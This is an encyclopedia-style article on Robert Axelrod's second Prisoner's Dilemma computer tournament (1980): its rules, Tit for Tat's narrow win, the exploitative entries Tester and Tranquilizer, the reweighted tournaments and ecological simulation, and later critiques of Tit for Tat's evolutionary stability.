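# Axelrod's second Prisoner's Dilemma tournament (1980)

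## The game, the first tournament and the rules of the second

Axelrod's second Prisoner's Dilemma tournament was a contest between computer programs, in which every program played the same two-choice game repeatedly against every other. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, published the results in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Entrants from six countries sent in 62 programs, and Axelrod added one that chose at random. Tit for Tat, the simplest program submitted, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It had already won Axelrod's smaller first tournament, and every entrant to the second knew this because he had sent them his analysis of the first. The second win became the basis of his book *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), about how cooperation can arise among self-interested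 parties with no authority over them.

### The game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher invented the Prisoner's Dilemma in about 1950, and A. W. Tucker formalised it soon afterwards. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows what the other is choosing. Axelrod used these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
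| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects, so it scores higher either way. But if both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Axelrod's example is two industrial countries with trade barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if both barriers came down, but each does better by keeping its own.

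Two conditions define the game. First, the payoffs must rank in this order, from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect (5 points here), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone (0). Second, the reward must exceed the average of the temptation and the sucker's payoff, which is 2.5 here, so that two players do better by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

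In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same pair plays many times, so each player can react to what the other has done. A rule is a program that picks each move from the history so far. But if both players know that the game lasts 200 moves, they still have reason to defect on every move. On move 200 there is no future left to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this on move 199, when nothing they do will affect move 200, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the first. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa set out this argument in *Games and Decisions*, the book from which Axelrod learned game theory as an undergraduate. In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation* (2023), Axelrod recalls accepting the logic but doubting that it described anyone. He would not have expected a real opponent who understood the game to reason back through 200 moves, and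 he would at least have tried some cooperation at the start to see whether it caught on.

The backward argument starts from the last move, so it doesn't work when players don't know which move will be last. Axelrod used *w* for the weight of the next move relative to the current one, but it can also represent the probability that the game continues. A payoff of 1 point on every move is worth 1 + *w* + *w*² + ..., which sums to 1/(1 − *w*).

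When *w* is high enough, cooperation can be the better choice, but no rule is best against every opponent. Axelrod proved this with two opponents. The best reply to a player who always defects is to defect every time. Against a player who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *w*), while defecting from the start is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). With these payoffs, cooperation is worth more whenever *w* is above one half, so no single rule is best against both opponents. How well a rule does depends on the rules it meets, and a tournament can measure this for at least one particular set of them.

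### Where the idea came from

In *How to Promote Cooperation*, a short note from 1992, Axelrod traced his interest in game theory to the risk of nuclear war. He thought the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma captured the conflict between what is good for one side and what is good for both, and he wanted to know how to play it well.

Axelrod could not find the answer in existing research. Psychologists had run hundreds of experiments with the game, but mostly on people who were new to it, which he thought was like trying to understand chess by watching beginners. Theorists had proposed several strategies but agreed on none. He also had an expert, the social scientist James March, play against a program. After a few moves, March was delighted to be ahead of the computer and did not notice that both of them were scoring badly. Axelrod concluded that studying skilled play required carefully designed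 strategies on both sides, worked out in advance for every contingency.

Axelrod programmed some of the published strategies to play each other, then asked other people for theirs. The format came from artificial intelligence. As a teenager with a summer job at a university computer centre, he had read Arthur Samuel's article about a checkers program that improved with practice until it could beat its author, and he had followed the computer chess tournaments that began in 1970. In *How Political Science Can Enrich Other Disciplines* (2014), the text of a prize lecture, he said that he had expected the winner to be complex, as good chess programs were, but this expectation was wrong.

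### The first tournament

For the first tournament, Axelrod invited mainly people who had published on game theory or the Prisoner's Dilemma. He received fourteen entries from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology. He added RANDOM, which cooperates or defects with equal probability, and ran a round robin in which each rule played every other rule, RANDOM and a copy of itself. Every game lasted exactly 200 moves, and he ran the round robin five times to make the scores more stable. Mutual cooperation throughout a game earned each player 600 points, and mutual defection throughout earned each 200.

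Tit for Tat won the first tournament with an average of 504 points. Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist and peace researcher at the University of Toronto, had submitted it. Axelrod had sent prospective entrants a description of a preliminary tournament in which Tit for Tat came second, and many of them tried to improve on it, but none of their modified versions scored as well.

The top eight entries were all nice, Axelrod's word for a rule that is never the first to defect, and none of the others was. (For this tournament he also counted rules that waited until the last couple of moves to defect first.) The nice entries scored between 472 and 504, and the best of the others scored 401. Nice rules earned about 600 points from each other, and there were enough of them to raise one another's averages well above the rest.

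A game between Tit for Tat and an entry by Johann Joss shows how occasional unprovoked defections could lower both players' scores. Joss's rule was Tit for Tat, except that it defected 10 per cent of the time after the other player cooperated. The two cooperated for five moves. On the sixth, Joss's rule defected at random. Tit for Tat copied the defection on the seventh, Joss's rule copied that on the eighth, and they continued to take turns defecting. On move 25, Joss's rule made a second random defection. This started another series of alternating defections on the moves where each player had still been cooperating, so from then on both defected on every move. Joss's rule won by 241 points to 236, but scored well under half of what it would have if both players had cooperated throughout.

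The ranking of the nice rules depended heavily on their games against Leslie Downing's program, which finished tenth. The program estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate after it had cooperated and after it had defected. It cooperated if the two probabilities differed enough and defected if they were similar, which suggested that the other player was not reacting to its moves. It initially set both probabilities at one half, as if the other player were unresponsive, so it opened every game with two defections. Tit for Tat and the runner-up, by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, responded in a way that moved the estimates towards cooperation, and each scored about 600 points in its game with the program. The other six nice entries scored between 158 and 309.

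Tit for Tat was not the best rule possible even in this field. Axelrod found three that would have beaten its 504 points had anyone entered them against the same opponents:

- Revised Downing, the same program with an optimistic starting assumption about the other player, would have averaged 542.
- Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row, would have averaged 532.
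- Look Ahead, modelled on the search techniques of chess programs, would have averaged 520.

Two of these had been available to the entrants. Tit for Two Tats was the sample program Axelrod mailed out to show how to write a submission, so anyone could have won by sending it back. Look Ahead had won the preliminary tournament. Axelrod concluded that the experts had been too competitive for their own good: too quick to defect unprovoked, too slow to forgive (to cooperate again after the other player has defected), and too pessimistic about how the other side would respond.

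### The second tournament

A different set of opponents might have produced a different winner, so Axelrod announced a second tournament and sent every entrant the full report on the first. They could read that Tit for Tat had won, why niceness and forgiveness had helped, and which three rules would have done even better. They also knew that all their rivals had read the same report. Its best advice was based on the first set of entries, and the report was about to change what people entered. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered Tit for Two Tats, one of the three rules, and it came twenty-fourth.

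Axelrod invited the game theorists back and recruited most of the new contestants through announcements in magazines for users of small computers. He received 62 entries, far more than he had anticipated, from the United States, Canada, Great Britain, Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand. Most of the contestants were computer hobbyists, one of them ten years old. The others included professors of physics, computer science and evolutionary biology, as well as of the five disciplines from the first tournament. He listed 43 programs in FORTRAN and 19 in BASIC, the language of the cheapest home machines. The programs ranged in length from Tit for Tat's 5 statements to 152.

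Anyone could submit any program, including one written by someone else. Entrants could therefore have submitted TIT FOR TAT, the winner of the first tournament, with a few lines of code, but only Rapoport did.

The format was again a round robin. There were 63 rules, including RANDOM, and each played five games against every other rule and against a copy of itself. That made 2,016 distinct pairings and about 1.5 million moves.

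*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), a modern reproduction of the contest, identifies the length of the games as the main change from the first tournament. Axelrod announced that each game would have a .00346 probability of ending after any given move (*w* = .99654). He chose this figure to give a median length of 200 moves, the length of the games in the first tournament. The chance that a game continues past 200 moves is .99654²⁰⁰, or almost exactly one half. The mean is higher, at 1/.00346 or about 289 moves, because a few games run very long.

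Axelrod drew five game lengths once, rather than drawing a new length for each game, and every pair of rules played those same five: 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves. They average 151, little more than half the theoretical mean. Five lengths drawn this way will average 151 or less about one time in eight, but the games were still much shorter than the ones the entrants had reason to design for. At this average length, unbroken mutual cooperation earns 3 × 151 = 453 points a game, and unbroken mutual defection earns 151. Points accumulate with each move, and the 308-move game supplies about two fifths of the moves behind each pair's result.

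All pairs played games of the same five lengths, so no rule could gain by drawing longer games than its rivals. The entrants did not know the lengths, so they could not write a program that cooperated for most of a game and defected at the end. At any move, however late, a player could expect about 288 more. Defecting against a cooperator gained 2 points immediately, but if it led to mutual defection for the rest of the game, it cost 2 points on each later move.

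The fixed length of the first tournament had done little harm in practice. Axelrod found that how the nice rules handled the last few moves hardly affected their scores, and none of the leading entries had followed the backward argument to its conclusion and defected throughout. Hiding the ending in the second tournament removed an objection in principle, since a critic could say that cooperation had survived the announced 200 moves only because the entrants had failed to think the game through.

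## Why Tit for Tat finished first

### The result

Tit for Tat averaged 434.73 points a game, compared with 453 for unbroken mutual cooperation. Danny Champion's entry came second with 433.88, Otto Borufsen's came third with 431.77, and RANDOM finished second from last with 237.22. Tit for Tat won by 0.85 points a game, or about 270 points out of 137,000 over the 315 games that each rule played. Champion's rule, which chooses partly at random, scores lower in the reruns reported in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*.

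Axelrod calculated that the entrants averaged 2.60 points a move, up from 2.10 in the first tournament. Mutual defection earns each player 1 point a move, and mutual cooperation earns 3.

Nice rules again did best. Thirty-nine of the 62 entries were nice, and they took 14 of the top 15 places. The exception, Paul Harrington's program, finished eighth and later died out in Axelrod's simulation of future tournaments. Fourteen of the bottom 15 rules were not nice. The correlation between niceness and score was .58, so niceness alone accounted for about a third of the variation in scores (.58² = .34).

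Little else about the entries or their authors helped predict the result. Professors did not do significantly better than hobbyists, nor Americans better than others, nor FORTRAN programs better than BASIC ones. Length made no significant difference either. Tit for Tat was the shortest entry, but two programs only one statement longer finished 54th and 57th, and the longest finished 43rd.

Tit for Tat finished ahead of the other nice rules because it scored more with the rules that were not nice. Two nice rules always cooperate with each other, so every nice rule scored exactly 453 points with each of the 39 nice rules, including its own copy. Their order therefore depended entirely on their scores with the other 24 rules, which were 23 entries and RANDOM. The published totals imply that Tit for Tat averaged about 405 points with those 24 and Tit for Two Tats about 334. James Friedman's entry,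 which cooperates until the other player first defects and then always defects, averaged about 263. It finished 52nd, the only nice rule in the bottom 15.

### Two lessons from the first tournament

Axelrod thought the entrants had drawn two different lessons from his report. Some had followed its advice to be nice and forgiving. Others had concluded that if everyone else was going to be nice and forgiving, they could gain by taking advantage of them. He inferred this from the programs and how they fared, and described it only as what "seems to have happened".

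Two exploitative programs were especially important in separating the nice rules. David Gladstein's Tester, which finished 46th, defects on the first move to see how the other player responds. If the other player ever defects, Tester cooperates and then plays Tit for Tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise it cooperates on moves 2 and 3 and then defects on every other move.

Craig Feathers's Tranquilizer, which finished 27th, usually cooperates for the first one or two dozen moves if the other player does, and then defects once without provocation. If the other player keeps cooperating, the defections become more frequent. But as long as Tranquilizer is averaging at least 2.25 points a move, it never defects twice in a row, and it defects on no more than a quarter of moves.

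Tester's games with Tit for Tat and with Tit for Two Tats begin like this, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | D | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit for Tat | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| | | | | | | | | |
| Tester | D | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Tit for Two Tats | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |

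In the first game, Tester gets 5 points on move 1 and Tit for Tat gets none. On move 2 Tit for Tat copies the defection while Tester cooperates, so the payoffs are reversed. Tester responds to the defection by cooperating on move 3 and copying Tit for Tat from then on. Tit for Tat also cooperates on move 3, and neither defects for the rest of the game. Each gets 5 points from the first two moves instead of the 6 it would have got from mutual cooperation, so each averages 452 instead of 453.

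In the second game, Tester never defects twice in a row, so Tit for Two Tats never retaliates. From move 4 on, every pair of moves earns Tester 8 points and Tit for Two Tats 3. Over the five game lengths, Tester defects on 376 of the 755 moves. It averages 603.4 points a game, and Tit for Two Tats averages 227.4, about half what Tit for Tat earned against Tester.

The three Revised Downing entries did just as badly, each scoring 227.4 with Tester. Stanley Quayle and Leslie Downing submitted the same program, finishing 38th and 40th, and eleven-year-old Steve Newman submitted a slightly modified version that finished 42nd. Their programs calculated that it was best to keep cooperating with a player who cooperated just over half the time. A single defection on move 2 would have ended the exploitation.

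A rule had to retaliate promptly and then stop retaliating. Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second*, part of a modern library of Prisoner's Dilemma programs, describes Champion's rule as cooperating for its first ten moves whatever happens and then playing Tit for Tat for fifteen. Tester can therefore defect on moves 1, 4, 6, 8 and 10 before Champion's rule responds. Champion's rule ends the exploitation by retaliating on move 11, and it averages 440. Friedman's rule retaliates as quickly as Tit for Tat, but it is still defecting when Tester cooperates on move 3 as an apology. Tester then copies that defection, and both defect for the rest of the game. Friedman's rule averages 158.

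Tranquilizer's defections were harder to detect, but Tit for Tat again scored higher against it than Tit for Two Tats did, averaging 446 points to 390. Tit for Two Tats fell 63 points short of the 453 it would have earned from mutual cooperation throughout an average game, a loss equivalent to about 21 unanswered defections.

Entrants who had learned to be forgiving lost points to entrants who had learned to exploit forgiveness. The exploiters did not do well either, because they used the same methods on everyone. Tester scored 603 points with Tit for Two Tats, but it also had games like the one with Robert Adams's entry, where both players scored 161, barely more than if both had defected throughout. Tester and Tranquilizer each improved on Tit for Tat's score with fewer than a third of the rules.

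### Winning without beating anyone

Tit for Tat did not outscore Tester, and it could not have outscored any other player in a game. The gap between two players' scores changes only when one defects and the other cooperates, which gains the defector 5 points on the other. Tit for Tat defects once for each defection by the other player, always one move later. By the end of a game it has therefore defected as often as the other player, or one time fewer if the other player defected on the last move. It finishes level or exactly 5 points behind, as when it lost to Joss's rule by 241 to 236 in the first tournament. Hofstadter (1983) explained to general readers in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* that Tit for Tat can at best tie.

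Tit for Tat could win without outscoring any opponent because the tournament added up points rather than counting victories. Tester beat Tit for Two Tats by 376 points a game and finished 22 places below it. When Axelrod had students play the game in class, he told them to score as many points as they could and to ignore whether the other player was ahead, but sooner or later one of them defected to get ahead and the other defected to avoid falling behind.

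Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. He called it clear because other players could easily recognise it and see that they would not gain by exploiting it. There is less evidence for clarity than for the other three properties, since he had no measure of it to compare with the scores. He also suggested that entrants may have designed their programs to do well with Tit for Tat because they expected to meet it. That is plausible, as they had all read that it won the first tournament, but in that case its fame would have helped it as well as its simplicity.

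The right amount of forgiveness depends on who else is playing, as the contrasting fortunes of Tit for Two Tats in the two tournaments show. Tit for Tat's win therefore did not establish that answering each defection with exactly one is best. Axelrod noted that nobody had submitted rules with a slightly different balance between punishment and forgiveness. Such entries might have settled the question, at least for this field. According to Hofstadter, Rapoport himself warned against overstating Tit for Tat's advantages and thought it was sometimes too harsh.

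### Five representatives

Tester and Tranquilizer account directly for only a small part of the 27-point difference between the final scores of Tit for Tat and Tit for Two Tats. Tit for Two Tats scored 225 points less than Tit for Tat with Tester and 56 less with Tranquilizer, but each was one opponent in 63, so together they lowered its average by about 4.5 points. The rest came from other rules that were not nice.

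To see the pattern across all 3,969 scores, Axelrod used stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time to find a small set that works well. He found that a rule's scores with just five others were enough to predict its tournament score closely:

*T* = 120 + .202(*S*6) + .198(*S*30) + .110(*S*35) + .072(*S*46) + .086(*S*27)

*T* is the predicted tournament score, and *S*6 is the rule's score with the entry that finished sixth, *S*30 its score with the thirtieth, and so on. Axelrod called these five entries representatives. Jim Graaskamp and Ken Katzen wrote the sixth-placed entry, Jonathan Pinkley the thirtieth and Robert Adams the thirty-fifth. The other two are Tester (46th) and Tranquilizer (27th).

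The scores predicted from the five representatives correlated with the actual scores at *r* = .979, so the representatives accounted for 96 per cent of the variance (*r*² = .96). A refit to scores from the modern reruns gives almost the same figure.

The coefficients are larger than the representatives' direct contributions to the average. Each point a rule scored with one of its 63 opponents added 1/63, or about .016, points to its average. Tester's coefficient is .072, more than four times as much, because rules that did badly with Tester also tended to do badly with other rules.

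The entries by Graaskamp and Katzen, Pinkley, and Adams are all nice. Every nice rule therefore scored 453 with each of them, and most of the rules that were not nice scored less with at least one. Harrington's program, for example, lost 37 points with Pinkley's Revised State Transition. Harrington had modified Tit for Tat so that it defected on move 37 and then with increasing probability, unless the other player retaliated immediately. Pinkley's program kept a running estimate of how likely the other player was to cooperate after each of the four outcomes of a move. As Harrington's defections accumulated, Pinkley's program calculated that it should stop cooperating after being exploited, and soon afterwards that it should not cooperate even after mutual cooperation. By then Harrington's program could not easily recover.

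Scores with Tester and Tranquilizer, two of the five representative rules, distinguished the nice rules from one another. Tit for Tat scored 452 with Tester and 446 with Tranquilizer, close to the 453 it scored with each of the other three. Axelrod attributed its victory to its good scores with all five.

That explains why Tit for Tat was near the top, but not why it was first. The equation predicts about 422 points for Tit for Tat, 13 below its actual score. It predicts about the same for Graaskamp and Katzen's entry, which finished sixth with 425.60. The 9 points between the two entries therefore come almost entirely from factors the equation leaves out. The equation's errors are usually under 10 points, which is small compared with the field's range of more than 200 points, but the top nine rules finished within 10 points of each other.

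### The reweighted tournaments

Axelrod also used the equation to ask whether Tit for Tat would have won against a different mix of opponents. He treated each representative as having a constituency, the part of the field whose influence its coefficient measured, and recalculated every score as if one constituency were five times as large. For a representative with coefficient *c*, a rule that scored *s* with it has a new total of

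*T*′ = *T* + 4*cs*

where *T* is now the rule's actual tournament score. Five representatives gave five hypothetical tournaments. For a sixth, he multiplied the residuals by five, the residual being the difference between a rule's actual score and the equation's prediction. Hofstadter described the variants as enlarging one of six classes of strategies, but the constituencies were not separate groups of programs: a typical rule belonged to several.

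Tit for Tat won five of the six and came second in the other. Axelrod's published scores also give the margins:

| Influence multiplied by five | Winner | Tit for Tat's margin over its nearest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Graaskamp and Katzen (*S*6) | Tit for Tat | 0.85 ahead |
| Revised State Transition (*S*30) | Leyland | 21.5 behind |
| Robert Adams (*S*35) | Tit for Tat | 0.85 ahead |
| Tester (*S*46) | Tit for Tat | 3.0 ahead |
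| Tranquilizer (*S*27) | Tit for Tat | 1.5 ahead |
| Residuals | Tit for Tat | about 0.45 ahead |

The exception was a rule by Robert Leyland of Auckland, New Zealand, that had finished 49th with 385.00 points. Like Tranquilizer, it starts by cooperating and then tests how much it can get away with. It scored 189 points less than Tit for Tat with Adams's entry and 101 less with Tranquilizer. But Revised State Transition was slow to stop cooperating with it, and there it scored 543 points, 90 more than Tit for Tat. Multiplying that representative's influence by five gives these totals:

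- Leyland: 385.00 + 4 × .198 × 543 = 815.1
- Tit for Tat: 434.73 + 4 × .198 × 453 = 793.5

By the same formula, Leyland's rule overtakes Tit for Tat once the influence reaches about 3.8 times its original size. This result depends partly on an error in Pinkley's entry, which did not always play as he intended. But Leyland's rule also came first in 0.8 per cent of the modern reruns, with no change to the weights.

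Axelrod called the five wins a very strong result. The overall rankings were stable, with scores in the hypothetical tournaments correlating with the actual ones at between .82 and .96. The evidence about first place is weaker than five wins out of six suggests, because three of the wins were close to automatic. Tit for Tat started in the lead. No rule had scored more than it did with Graaskamp and Katzen's entry or with Tester, and only one had done so with Adams's entry, by 0.8 points. Giving those games more weight could hardly have removed Tit for Tat's lead. All the nice rules had scored 453 with Graaskamp and Katzen's entry and with Adams's, so those two variants changed neither the order of the nice rules nor the 0.85-point gap between first and second.

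That leaves three variants that Tit for Tat could realistically have lost. It lost one by a wide margin and won the other two by 1.5 points and about half a point.

The method also could not introduce an opponent that nobody had submitted. As Hofstadter explained, such variants require no new games because they reweight the scores in the original 63-by-63 table and add them up again. They can show what would have happened with more programs like Tester, but not with a program that exploited Tit for Tat's weaknesses or an improved version of Tit for Tat that no entrant had thought of.

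Several of the highest-ranking entries tried to improve on Tit for Tat by following it but giving up on a player that seemed random or very uncooperative. Borufsen's third-placed program, as Axelrod-Python describes it, checked for such a player every 25 moves and also had ways to escape from mutual defection and alternating retaliation. In Axelrod's view, programs that tried to identify hopeless opponents often gave up on ones that a more patient rule could have brought back to cooperation. The idea worked better against different opponents in a tournament of 53 programs that Hofstadter and Marek Lugo ran at Indiana University, where several modified versions of Tit for Tat beat the original. These versions were slightly better at detecting an unresponsive player and defected on every move once they found one.

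## The ecological simulation and the 1984 book

In each reweighted tournament, Axelrod changed the mix of opponents once, by an amount he chose. In the ecological simulation, the scores determined how the mix changed over a long series of hypothetical tournaments. He assumed that people would drop rules that had done badly and copy rules that had done well, so a rule that got its points from weak opponents would meet fewer of them in each new tournament.

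### How the simulation works

All 63 rules start with equal shares of a population. In each generation, a rule meets the others in proportion to their shares, and its own next share is

*x*′ = *x* · *f* / *F*

where *x* is the rule's current share, *f* is its average score against the current population, and *F* is the mean score of the whole population. Rules that score above the mean grow, and the rest shrink. As with the reweighted tournaments, Axelrod needed no new games. The mean score in the actual tournament was about 388. In the first step, therefore, Tit for Tat's share grew by 12 per cent (434.73/388 = 1.12) and RANDOM's fell by 39 per cent (237.22/388 = 0.61).

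In biology, the score would stand for the number of offspring. Axelrod thought the same arithmetic could describe people who try several strategies and keep the best, people who imitate others, or politicians who lose office when their methods fail. The simulation depends on the exact payoffs. Adding 10 points to every payoff would leave each player's best choice unchanged but bring the ratios of the scores closer to 1, so the strategies' shares of the population would change more slowly.

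A population of just three rules shows how an exploitative rule can rise and then fall. These are their scores with one another, and their averages when each has a third of the population:

| | With Tit for Tat | With Tit for Two Tats | With Tester | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 453 | 453 | 452 | 452.7 |
| **Tit for Two Tats** | 453 | 453 | 227.4 | 377.8 |
| **Tester** | 452 | 603.4 | 451 | 502.1 |

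The population mean is 444.2, so Tester's next share is ⅓ × 502.1/444.2, or 37.7 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives these percentages:

| Generation | Tit for Tat | Tit for Two Tats | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 34.0 | 28.4 | 37.7 |
| 5 | 36.2 | 11.3 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 37.5 | 2.3 | 60.2 |
| 14 | 38.0 | 0.5 | 61.5 |
| 1,000 | 84 | 0 | 16 |

Tester scores 150.4 points more than Tit for Tat when playing Tit for Two Tats, and 1 point less when playing either of the other two rules. If *y* is the share of Tit for Two Tats, Tester's average is 151.4*y* − 1 points above Tit for Tat's. Tester grows faster until *y* falls below 1/151.4, about 0.7 per cent, in generation 14. After that, Tit for Tat has the advantage, but only by about one point in 450. Tester peaks at about 62 per cent of the population, and Tit for Tat does not overtake it until about generation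 235.

### Axelrod's run

In the simulation with all 63 rules, the eleven lowest-ranked lost half their initial share within five generations. By generation 50, the bottom third of the field had almost disappeared and most of the middle third had begun to shrink.

Harrington's program, which was not nice, lasted much longer. In the tournament it had scored at least 500 points with 11 of the rules, including Tit for Two Tats and all three Revised Downing entries, and its share grew for about 200 generations. But the other nine rules in the top ten had all scored 453 with one another, and Harrington's program had scored less than that with seven of them. As the rules it could exploit died out, the remaining opponents did better with one another than it did with them, and by generation 1,000 it was extinct.

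Tit for Tat led the simulation throughout. On Axelrod's chart, its share of the population rose from 1/63 at the start to roughly one seventh by generation 1,000. In *Twenty Years on*, a review of later work on Axelrod's results, Hoffmann (2000) puts the combined share of all the rules that reciprocated cooperation at about three quarters.

The shares stop changing once only nice rules are left. They all score 453 with one another, so *f* equals *F* for each rule, and every share is multiplied by 1. Tit for Tat therefore gained its lead while exploitative rules remained, and the size of that lead depends on how common each rule was at the start. In a 1998 review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the game theorist Ken Binmore reports that the economist Bruce Linster reran the simulation from the full range of starting shares. Tit for Tat ended with the largest share only about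 a quarter of the time. Binmore contrasts this with Tit for Tat's five wins out of six in Axelrod's work, but Axelrod got those by reweighting a single tournament, not by running the simulation from six starting points.

Binmore also discusses John Nachbar's objection that Axelrod had simulated games of fixed length, in which only constant defection should survive. He agrees that the games had fixed lengths but thinks this made little difference. None of the 63 rules tried to exploit the ending, and Linster got similar results when he used indefinite repetition instead.

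The lack of mutation is a more serious limitation. Axelrod called the simulation ecological, not evolutionary, because no new rule can enter it. Extinct rules cannot return either, which Hoffmann considers an undesirable feature. The simulation therefore never tests a population of nice rules against a new exploiter. In the three-rule example, a few Testers entering a population of Tit for Tat and Tit for Two Tats would outscore both whenever Tit for Two Tats made up more than 0.7 per cent of the population. Before the Testers arrived, nothing would keep Tit for Two Tats below that level, because the two nice rules would score the same.

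### Stability and clusters

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod asked how cooperation could start among players who all defect, what kind of rule does well in a mixed population, and whether such a rule can resist newcomers once everyone uses it. He used the tournament and the simulation as evidence on mixed populations, and algebra for the other two questions.

Axelrod called a rule collectively stable if, when everyone uses it, no single newcomer using a different rule can outscore the population. The newcomer meets only the established rule, so it succeeds only if it scores more against that rule than the rule scores against itself.

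Axelrod needed to check only two challengers to Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat's next move depends only on the challenger's last one, so a challenger can do no better than repeat a pattern of one or two moves. The only such patterns that could outscore mutual cooperation are constant defection and alternating between defection and cooperation. Tit for Tat scores 3/(1 − *w*) with itself. Constant defection scores no more than this when *w* is at least 1/2, the same threshold as against a player who never forgives. Alternation scores 5/(1 − *w*²), which is no more when *w* is at least 2/3. Tit for Tat is therefore collectively stable when *w* is at least 2/3, a threshold far below the second tournament's value.

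But always defecting is collectively stable at every value of *w*. A lone newcomer among defectors gets 1 point on each move when it defects and nothing when it cooperates. So if everyone starts out always defecting, no individual has a reason to try anything else.

Axelrod's answer was that newcomers might arrive in clusters and meet one another more often than chance would predict. At *w* = .9, two defectors earn 10 points each from their whole series of moves. Tit for Tat earns 9 with a defector, because it loses a point on the first move, but 30 with another Tit for Tat. If a fraction *p* of its interactions are with its own kind, it does better than the defectors when

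30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10

or when *p* is more than 1/21, just under 5 per cent. Longer relationships lower the requirement. Axelrod wrote that one interaction in a thousand would be enough at the tournament's value of *w*, although his formula gives about one in 580.

A cluster of defectors cannot displace an established nice rule that can resist a lone defector, because no newcomers can earn more from each other than the nice rule's users already earn from each other. Cooperation, by contrast, can spread from a small cluster, and Axelrod compared this asymmetry to a ratchet. The argument assumes that the established rule stays in place, with everyone still ready to retaliate.

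Axelrod's main historical example was the tacit truces between British and German units on the Western Front in the First World War. The same battalions faced each other for long periods and could answer any attack, so both sides often held their fire. The truces ended when headquarters ordered raids, which it could check by counting prisoners and casualties. Binmore objects that the soldiers, unlike Tit for Tat, did not begin by cooperating. Axelrod describes how restraint began, when shared mealtimes and bad weather interrupted the fighting, but his model does not include that stage.

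### Advice and biology

Axelrod drew four pieces of advice from the tournaments and the algebra: don't be envious, don't be the first to defect, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. Players avoid envy, in his sense, by comparing their score with what someone else could have earned in their place, not with the other player's score.

Axelrod acknowledged that defecting first makes sense if the two players are unlikely to meet again, or if nobody will reciprocate cooperation. He recommended answering one defection with one defection, but only as a rough guide for a wide range of settings.

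The warning against cleverness has the weakest statistical support, since long programs did no worse on average than short ones. Axelrod based it on particular failures. Some programs tried to predict the other player's moves without allowing for how their own moves would affect them. Others were so complicated that they looked random, which gave the other player no reason to cooperate.

Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton extended the theory to organisms that cannot plan or understand what they are doing. Their paper appeared in *Science* in 1981, and a revised version became a chapter of the book. In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) count the *Science* paper among three classic papers that had a notable impact on the field.

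Axelrod and Hamilton argued that even bacteria can play a conditional strategy if they react to what their neighbours do. Retaliation has to reach the organism that defected, so the partners must recognise each other or stay together. This could explain why small fish that clean parasites off larger ones live around reefs and coasts, where animals keep to fixed territories, but seem to be absent from the open sea. The theory also predicts that cooperation will fail when a partner is likely to die soon. As a possible example, Axelrod and Hamilton gave gut bacteria that are normally harmless but contribute to dangerous infections after the gut is perforated. They offered some applications only as speculation, including one to the chromosome errors behind Down's syndrome.

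### Is Tit for Tat really stable?

Biologists usually apply a stricter test than Axelrod's. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973, and Leimar and McNamara explain that an evolutionarily stable strategy must meet two conditions. First, no mutant can score more against the strategy than the strategy scores against itself. Second, if a mutant scores the same, the strategy must score more against the mutant than the mutant scores against its own kind.

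Tit for Tat fails the second condition. Tit for Tat and a player who always cooperates each score 453 when they meet, and two players who always cooperate also score 453 each. Axelrod wrote that his definition and the stricter one were equivalent for nice rules, and he and Hamilton described Tit for Tat as evolutionarily stable. The tie with constant cooperation shows that this was a mistake.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that no pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random, can pass the test. Their argument uses two kinds of mutant at once. Suppose that a population of Tit for Tat contains a few players of Tit for Two Tats and a few of Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects on the first move and then copies. Tit for Tat retaliates against the opening defection, and the two rules take turns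 defecting from then on. Tit for Two Tats does not retaliate, so both players cooperate from the second move. At *w* = .9, Tit for Tat earns 23.7 points against the suspicious rule and Tit for Two Tats earns 27. Tit for Tat and Tit for Two Tats score the same in all their other games, so Tit for Two Tats spreads as long as new mutations keep supplying the suspicious rule.

A similar pair of mutants exists for any pure strategy. One behaves exactly like the established strategy until the other makes an unexpected move, and then responds in a way that scores higher than the established strategy's response would. Boyd and Lorberbaum concluded that this cast doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about the evolution of reciprocity.

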